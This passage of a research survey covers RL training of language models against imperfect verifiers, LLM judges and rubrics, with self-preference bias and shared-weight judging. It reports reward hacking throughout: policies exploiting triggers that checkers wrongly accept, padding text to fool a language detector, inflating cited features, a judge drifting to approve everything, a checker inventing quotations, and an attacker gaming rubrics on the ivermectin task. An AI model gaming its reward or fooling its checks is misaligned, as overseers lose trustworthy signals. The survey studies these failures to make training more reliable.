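The collapse under word B is harder to explain with J than the invented example is. This checker never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 − FPR, which cannot fall below zero. According to the law of motion, training should have stalled at worst. The exact update doesn't explain the collapse either, because right answers and word-B answers earn the same reward, so their ratio on each prompt would never change.

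Real training differs from both descriptions in ways that could produce the collapse. Rad and colleagues show that when several responses earn the same reward, GRPO's gradient steps favour the one that is already more common. If accepted nonsense is five times as common as a right answer, one step raises its log-weight five times as much. The paper applies this to competition among right answers, but the algebra is the same for wrong answers that the checker accepts, so an accepted error can displace a right answer without outscoring it. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, a habit rewarded on hard problems can also spread to easy ones.

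Egashira and colleagues propose a measure that does better than an error rate. They collect the responses that contain a trigger and average their advantages under the exact checker. The result, the conditional advantage, is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than others. They computed it for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses, then trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted anything containing one phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

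| Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

If the checker wrongly rewards a common phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers, training collapses. If the phrase is rarer, ordinary learning suppresses it before the false reward can establish it, and the policy does almost as well as with an error-free checker. If the phrase tends to appear in right answers, it spreads along with them until the checker accepts nearly everything and learning plateaus.

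Several variations show how little the initial error rate reveals:

- Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer lowered the initial false-positive rate but gave worse results than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo.
- A checker that rejected every answer in English started with a false-negative rate close to 1, and so a J close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved anyway. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector.
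- When word B earned a false reward only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it and training ran close to normal.
- An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote word B in training, so the error had no effect on it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one on some steps. Using the exact checker once every 10 steps largely repaired the plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Using it every second step prevented the collapse. Even then, the policy kept using the trigger in most cases, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every output and so provided no training signal, which left the policy to learn only from the steps with the exact checker.

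### Training against errors nobody planted

These experiments used arithmetic and errors written by hand, and a language model's errors are messier. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes two runs in which a language model replaced the unit tests and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy was again Qwen3 8B:

| Source of reward | Peak validation reward | Final validation reward |
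|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (mean of four seeds) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30B judge (one seed) | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge (one seed) | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the outputs the smaller judge accepted were less often correct. The policy trained against the smaller judge peaked by step 39 and then declined, while the reward from that judge kept rising. This is consistent with the policy exploiting the judge. But the comparison can't show which property of the smaller judge caused the decline, because there was only one run per judge and each judge was measured only on its own policy's outputs.

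In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. A program can list the features of the request that determine each decision, so it can score the explanations exactly. Training on this exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model trained on it learned to cite more and more features, and its reward reached 0.940 while its exact score fell to 0.667.

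The faulty checker also did damage in all ten replication runs. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but its size varied too much to predict. An LLM judge did no measurable harm in the same study, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest.

Some naturally occurring false positives stay harmless during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accept certain wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20, and that the policy did not produce more of them over 800 steps. These errors are systematic, but the policy does not seem to have learned to cause them.

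### How the conflicting results fit together

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than how often they occur. They report that random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or have limited effects.

The difference between random and systematic errors explains some of the disagreement between studies that find imperfect rewards good enough and studies that find noisy data destructive. The first group flipped rewards at random. In one case, flipping them on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. The second group used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, which lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.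 Such labels reinforce the model's existing mistakes, as a wrong majority vote does.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* found losses of up to 30.7 points from purely random flips. Gupta and Joshi attribute the losses partly to the training setup, which had a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no cap on the size of each update. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test.

J does not fully explain the effects of random errors either. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4 and the law predicts only slower learning. Overall accuracy is also only a rough guide. In one reviewed study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

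The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most worked on mathematics. There are fewer results for rubric judges, which can make both kinds of error on every criterion. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap to be the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the law of motion for random errors.

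## What happens when a model judges its own answers

In the first self-rewarding loop, Llama 2 70B wrote answers and then graded them. A model that grades its own answers can make the same random and systematic errors as any other judge. It may also overrate its own writing, and every training step that changes its answers can also change how it grades.

### Separating bias from better answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A judge that usually picks its own answers may not have this bias, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's verdicts with gold judgments, which combine the verdicts of three other strong models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3%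 of the time. The gold judgments favored the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time, so the Qwen model slightly underrated itself. It would have looked biased if compared only with the Llama model, which preferred the Qwen answers 50.0% of the time.

This comparison can still make random judging look like bias. In the same study, the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct rated itself 41.7 points above its gold win rate. If a model's answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons but it picks winners by coin toss, it will give itself a win rate of about 50%, which is 45 points too high, without favouring its own answers.

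Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, swap in another model's answer that was also worse, and ask the judge to compare again. A judge that votes for the substitute as often as for its own answer is uncertain, not biased. Across 16 models and 9 datasets, they attribute 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods to this uncertainty, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. Their results on AlpacaEval include:

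| Judge | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

After the correction, the excess self-preference grows with model size, whereas Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger Qwen models. Some of the excess may be justified, because the method only ensures that both answers lose to the reference, and a large model's losing answers may still be better than the substitutes. An answer key removes most of this doubt, since both answers are then wrong. On a reading test with a key, two judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout voted for its own 6.5 points more often.

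In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use only pairs of answers whose average scores from two strong judges differ by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The paired answers are only roughly equal in quality, because the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average. Among 20 models, those that judged well often showed more self-preference, which fits the corrected figures above.

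### Whether itemised criteria remove the bias

A yes-or-no criterion seems to leave a judge less room for favouritism than an overall impression does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve models from five families, each as both writer and judge. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its false-positive rate on outputs from unrelated families. A ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of models from unrelated families.

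The study used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The study turned 5,685 of its unit tests into criteria, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test. HealthBench contains medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria written by people. It has no answer key showing which criteria a response meets, so the study used the majority vote of five of the judges as the reference.

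| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Objective criteria did not remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven were above 1, but the paper reports only two as statistically significant, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. On HealthBench, six ratios were clearly above 1 and four were clearly below.

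GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because its denominator is small. Its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed other models' failing programs. Problem difficulty may also raise the ratio, since strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the groups where it had failures to judge. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither clearly different from 1.

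Even this control can't establish that a model favours its own answers. A model that overlooks a bug while writing a program will probably overlook it again when checking the program, and difficulty averaged over twelve judges doesn't capture the errors that one particular model tends to miss. Whether the cause is favouritism or shared errors matters little for training, because in both cases the judge accepts the kind of wrong answers that the policy writes, which lowers Youden's index on the policy's outputs.

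The bias also inflated the overall scores that models gave themselves on HealthBench. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B's score for itself was almost 11 points out of 100 too high, and GPT-5's was 4.6 points too high. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe faults and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker on instruction following.

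Using criteria reduces self-preference compared with asking which of two answers is better. On IFEval, direct comparison produced much more self-preference than criteria did, but a single overall score produced about the same amount as criteria did. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference in direct comparisons by 31.5% on average by having judges compare one dimension at a time. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference, and concluded that rubric design is not an effective way to control it.

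### Familiarity, recognition and labels

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. A model's own text has low perplexity for it, meaning that the model assigns the text a high average probability per token, and judges may prefer text that is easy for them to predict. Other proposed causes are that the model recognises its own writing, or that it reacts to being told who wrote the text. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the familiarity explanation.

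Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measured preference for the judge's family. It compared how much support each family's answers got from that family's judge and from the other three judges. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mostly measures which family writes better. That method would have given Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, although the corrected figure is 7.6 for both.

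This preference was closely related to familiarity. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text, so the family's tokens were about twice as probable on average. Adding this difference to a statistical model of the verdicts cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The paper presents this as a description, not proof of a cause, because anything else that makes text typical of a family would also make it more probable.

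*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without using model-written text. Ten models each picked 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200, repeated this thirty times, and then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. The wording was the same for every model, but the choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. When selections weren't labelled as the judge's own or another's, self-preference among eight of the judges was 0.003 points after controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The other two judges hardly distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. Including them raised the figure to 0.181, but the effect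 across all ten was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary between judges.

The two results are compatible. If judges favour familiar wording, the preference should disappear when every model uses the same sentences. The second study shows that judges don't automatically favour their own choices, but it could not test whether they favour familiar wording.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference under rubrics correlated more with a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs than with perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences among answers in different languages and the perplexity of those answers. Rewriting the answers can weaken the cues that cause the bias, whatever they are. When Chen and colleagues had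 a third model rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Authorship labels also affect grades. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described selections of matched quality to judges either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections labeled as the judge's own received an average grade of about 4.9, compared with 4.5 for those labeled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges showed this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, however, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Hiding authorship therefore looks sensible but can't be relied on to remove the bias.

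These causes matter differently in training, where the policy writes all the responses that it grades. A bonus that every response receives, such as one from a label, cancels out. Familiarity does not cancel, because some of a policy's responses are more probable than others. Suppose the judge's score is q(x, y) + λ log π_old(y|x), where q is a fair score and λ is the strength of the familiarity bonus. The exact update, in a calculation that none of these papers makes, is then

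π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(q(x, y)/β)

The bonus adds some sharpening to the effect of the judge's reward. When λ = β, it squares the old probabilities, as one round of the likelihood loop does at β = 1.

### Panels of related judges

Using a panel may dilute any one judge's preferences. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families had less self-preference than the individual judges and was at least as accurate, though some bias remained. Awuni and colleagues report that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

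Comparing judges on the same answers also helps in interpreting the HealthBench results. Pombal and colleagues cite the Gemma judges' high scores for Gemma 3 4B as a family effect. But Qwen3 30B overrated that model by 4.9 points, more than the two larger Gemma judges did (3.1 and 4.4). Much of the overrating looks like an error that judges from several families share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such shared errors in nine judges from seven families. The judges labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

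effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for independent judges. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

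Many of these items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, so some of the shared "errors" may be interpretations that differ from the human majority's. But the effective number of votes was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

During training, the policy can also learn to write responses that all the judges wrongly accept. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses a related problem in fact-checking, where judges without reference material may all miss the same altered facts. In high-risk cases, it treats their agreement as unreliable and checks what they accepted against sources.

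### How shared weights can inflate the reward

With a separate judge, the policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores more highly. When one set of weights θ does both jobs, the score of an unchanged response can rise too. Writing r_θ for the judge's average score, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

average of r_θ(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) + average of ∇ r_θ(x, y)

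The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the judge's scores for responses the policy already writes. Both increase the objective, and nothing in the objective makes the optimiser favour better answers.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and its judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The average reward is then 0.55. It rises to 0.69 if the share of good answers increases to 70%, but also if the answers stay the same and the judge accepts 48% of the bad ones. If the judge accepts everything, the average reward is 1, which is higher than the 0.9 the original judge would give if every answer were good.

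GRPO ordinarily treats the reward as a fixed number, which leaves out the second part. But training the model on its answers still changes the weights that the judge uses. If training also rewards the judge's own "yes" verdicts, the second part returns.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on prompts with the same types of instruction as IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 had turned each prompt into a checklist, and Command R7B judged its own responses item by item. In the simplest version, which used the model's own verdicts to train it both to answer and to judge, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving nearly every item. All responses then earn about the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

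They added three stabilisers:

- The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces random variation in the reward.
- The model also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. A recent response enters this training set with a "yes" label for an item if at least 75% of the votes were yes, and with a "no" label if at most 37.5% were.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item.

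| Judge | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Shared weights, no stabilisers | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, weak penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |

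A frozen copy of the model cannot become more permissive as a judge, and accuracy did not fall in the run that used one. It did not rise either, so the initial model's verdicts were too poor to improve its answers even without a collapse. All four stabilised runs used labelled examples, and their gain of up to 3 points may have come as much from the labels as from preventing collapse. Those runs also lasted only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the stabilisers would have worked for 400. With larger, separate judges, the same model reached 84% or 85% accuracy.

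The penalty applies to any item with a "yes" vote in a response that failed some other item, so it also discourages correct approvals. This may be why the weaker penalty worked better.

### A judge that trains on its own grades

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the collapse on a different task. It trained a model to judge other models' responses and used a copy of that model as a checker. The judge reads a conversation, a response and a list of criteria, then explains its reasoning and answers yes or no on each criterion. The checker reads all of this and grades the judge's work from 0 to 4, and this grade is the only reward. Training updates the judge, and the checker receives the new weights after every step.

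The form of the checker's output turned out to be decisive. In an early version, the checker also answered yes or no on each criterion, and its reward was the share of "yes" answers. The authors argue that this creates a shortcut, because an update that makes the judge say "yes" more often does the same to the checker. They call the separation of the two output formats "interface decoupling". Between steps 10 and 100 the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B changed as follows:

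| | Yes/no checker | Checker with a 0–4 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate of "yes" | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.707 → 0.695 |
| Reward, on a 0–1 scale | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

The reward rose in both versions, but only the decoupled judge became more accurate. In the yes/no version, the reward became inflated even though training updated only the judge's output. Leniency can therefore spread from one role to the other through shared weights, even when training doesn't directly reward a lenient checker.

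Decoupling did not keep the reward reliable indefinitely. The researchers therefore monitored training on 100 prompts with labels that people had verified, and used a score called Pairwise Advantage Validity:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

A is the judge's accuracy, and e is the average error of the checker's grades, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The error counts twice because training compares two grades at a time, and both can be wrong. On Qwen3.5-9B, V peaked at step 130:

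| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the monitor | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error, in points out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Accuracy on HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

After step 130, accuracy on the monitor kept rising while performance on other tasks fell back. The warning sign was the checker's error. By the end, the checker was giving 3s and 4s to mediocre judging and sometimes inventing quotations to justify a high grade. The formula gives a V of about 0.70 at step 200, down from 0.742 at the peak. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval at the peak is 0.685 to 0.797, so the stopping point is known only roughly. The decline also varied between models. Qwen3.6-27B lost almost nothing on HealthBench by the end and improved on one other benchmark.

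Updating the checker along with the judge helped. The judge reached only 62.7% on the monitor with a frozen checker and 73.1% with a larger, separate 27B checker. The results only partly support the authors' conclusion that a static outside checker cannot replace one that learns with the judge. The separate checker led to worse judging on HealthBench (79.8% against 85.9%) but slightly better judging on two other benchmarks.

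The better judge was also somewhat useful for training a policy. DPO on pairs labeled by that judge raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on graduate-level science questions from 80.9% to 81.5%, while pairs from the untrained judge lowered it to 79.0%.

The model had outside help. The criteria came from an existing dataset, 16 models wrote the responses to be judged, and people verified the labels used to decide when to stop. Unlike a policy that grades its own answers, the judge also had no control over the responses it graded.

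### Predicting an outside judge

Small models may have some information about the quality of their answers, despite Command R7B's poor verdicts. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base to answer open-ended prompts and then predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would give its answers on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. The model had a few examples in its prompt but no training for the task. The judge's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five random digits. The model's calibration, defined as (1 − average error/9)², was 0.63 on one dataset, which corresponds to an average error of nearly 2 points, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others.

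Random digits are an easy baseline to beat because the judge's scores cluster in the middle of the scale. A model could beat it by always predicting the most common scores. The figures also don't show whether the model can rank several of its own answers to the same prompt, which a training reward has to do.

Zhang and colleagues then improved the predictions with only 160 prompts. They alternated between reinforcement learning, which used GPT-5.4's scores to reward both good answers and accurate predictions, and fine-tuning on the judge's actual scores. The fine-tuning applied only to the tokens that state the predicted scores, so it did not train the answers directly. Calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the average quality of the answers, as scored by GPT-5.4, rose from 0.64 to 0.70. Both measures also improved when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were not used in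 training, served as judges. The researchers ran each setting once and used no human ratings in the evaluation.

The method used GPT-5.4's scores as outside information throughout training. These scores also removed the model's incentive to be lenient, because a model that overrated its answers would predict GPT-5.4's scores badly and lose reward. The method never used the model's own scores to reward its answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether those scores could replace an outside judge.

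## How errors build up in a rubric pipeline

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. Each narrow judgment is easier to get right, but the reward now also depends on which questions the rubric contains and how the pipeline combines the answers. Errors can enter at every step, and a better judge removes only some of them.

### One response from criteria to update

This example reuses the miniature rubric for "Why is the sky blue?" with a new response: "Air scatters blue light more than red because blue light travels faster." The first half is correct, but the reason is false because all colours travel through air at practically the same speed. The scores are again invented.

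First, a language model writes the criteria. The four in this rubric concern scattering, the Sun, the missing violet and the sea. None requires the rest of the response to be true, so the false reason doesn't lower the score. This is a specification error, a fault in the criteria. Criteria can also be vague, repeat one another or reward the wrong thing.

A judge then checks each criterion. The response never mentions the Sun, but a lenient judge may consider the light's source obvious and mark that criterion as met. The criterion is reasonable, but the verdict is wrong. A judge with a self-preference makes more of these mistakes on its own model's answers.

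Next, the pipeline adds up the weights. The response earns 1.0 for scattering, 0.7 for the Sun and 0.9 for leaving out the sea, for a total of 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90. With correct verdicts it would earn 0.66. The weights are also part of the specification, and they don't make the "essential" scattering criterion essential in practice. A response that never says that air scatters blue light also earns 0.66 if it mentions the Sun, explains the missing violet and leaves out the sea, because the 0.7 and 0.3 make up for the missing 1.0.

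Finally, GRPO normalises the scores within the group. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all score 0.66. The wrongly credited response then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the others get −0.38. The advantage would still be +2.65 if the wrong verdict had been on the optional criterion, which is worth only 0.3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. When the other scores are nearly equal, a small mistake affects the update as much as a large one, but a mistake that the judge makes on all eight responses cancels out.

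The total error splits into two parts:

reward − true quality = (reward − score with correct verdicts) + (score with correct verdicts − true quality)

If the designer would rate this response at 0.40, the total error is 0.50. Wrong verdicts contribute 0.24, which a better judge can remove, and the specification contributes 0.26, which only a better rubric can remove. These two sources of error are harder to separate when a criterion is vague, because then it has no correct verdict.

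Purely random wrong verdicts do little harm on average. If the judge's error rates are the same on every criterion, the errors only multiply the average differences between responses by J, as they do for a single yes-or-no verdict. The remaining noise should average out with more criteria.

### Why adding criteria stops helping

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, bound the chance that a rubric ranks two responses wrongly. They treat each criterion as a vote on which response is better. On average the vote points toward the better response by some amount, its edge, and the rest of the vote is noise. Let a be the weighted sum of the edges and σ² the variance of the weighted sum of the noise. Then

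P(wrong ranking) ≤ exp(−a² / 2σ²)

The ranking is wrong only if the noise outweighs a. If the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², the chance of this is at most exp(λ²σ²/2 − λa) for any positive λ. Setting λ = a/σ² minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

For m equally weighted criteria with the same edge μ, the same noise variance s² and the same correlation ρ between the noise of any two, the bound becomes

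exp(−m μ² / (2 s² [1 + (m − 1) ρ]))

The table applies this formula to invented values, μ = 0.5 and s² = 1. The last two columns give the exact chance of a wrong ranking if the noise is normal:

| Criteria | Bound, independent | Bound, ρ = 0.3 | Exact, independent | Exact, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 54% | 75% | 13% | 23% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% | 5.7% | 21% |
| 20 | 8% | 69% | 1.3% | 19% |
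| 40 | 0.7% | 67% | under 0.1% | 19% |
| No limit | 0% | 66% | 0% | 18% |

Each new criterion keeps lowering the error when the noise is independent, but with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the first five criteria bring most of the benefit, and the exact error never falls below 18% however many more are added. As with Kohli's panel of judges, any number of correlated criteria is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, which here is about 3.3. Criteria share noise when several of them cover nearly the same thing, or when one misreading of the response makes several verdicts wrong.

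The bound also requires every criterion to have a positive edge. If two of ten independent criteria tend to favour the worse response, with edges of −0.5, a falls from 5 to 3 and the bound rises from 29% to 64%. Shen and colleagues found that carelessly written rubrics can be worse than none. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone. Accuracy below 50% suggests that some criteria favoured the worse response, although tied scores may also have counted as errors. When the model saw sample responses before writing the criteria, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

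All these error rates apply to pairs from a fixed source. As training changes the responses, a criterion's edge can shrink or turn negative.

### What a finite rubric leaves out

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, credits Gupta and colleagues with showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions. Gupta and colleagues proposed CARMO, which writes new criteria for each context. In its strongest form, the claim is that any fixed, finite set of criteria fails to approximate some true reward function.

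A counting argument (not taken from either work) proves this for yes-or-no criteria. Twenty criteria allow 2²⁰ patterns of verdicts, about a million. There are far more possible responses than that, so some must share a pattern, and those get the same score whatever the rubric's weights. If the true reward ranks one of them above another, the rubric scores don't reflect the difference.

We can conclude very little about a typical reward from this. In the argument, the true reward is chosen after the criteria are fixed, but designers don't choose their goals to defeat their own rubrics. The missed difference may be tiny or may concern responses the policy never writes. The argument also gives no reason to prefer writing new criteria for each prompt, since those rubrics are finite too.

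*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how often rubrics fail for rewards that people actually want. It used tasks whose question calls for a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. One task requires a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence contains no trials on preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the absence of trials as proof of no effect and gave full marks on this point for "0.0%". An attacking model answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge followed the rubric correctly, so this is a pure specification error.

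The researchers had eleven models write rubrics, then asked Claude Opus 5 to write an answer that would score highly on each. They counted a rubric as exploited if that answer scored at least as high as the honest one but violated a prepared list of what the evidence permits. On 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics built from the prepared lists, which the eleven models could not see, were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so adequate finite rubrics exist for them.

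An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for one version of GPT-5.6, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Which flaws a rubric has also depends largely on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks.

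The absolute rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on which of three models did the checking. The attacker is also given the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually receives only rewards. The test therefore identifies exploitable flaws in the rubrics but doesn't predict which of them a policy will learn to exploit during training.

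### Training with a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated wrong verdicts from specification errors in actual training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, the two runs differed only in the judge, which was weak in one (GPT-4o-mini) and strong in the other (GPT-OSS-120B). The judge graded all the criteria for a response in a single call, so one misreading could affect several verdicts.

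A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses as the training judge, using the same rubrics, but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check and computed the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
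| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy, peak and end | 0.293, 0.277 | 0.319, 0.316 |
| Growth in response length, medical | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

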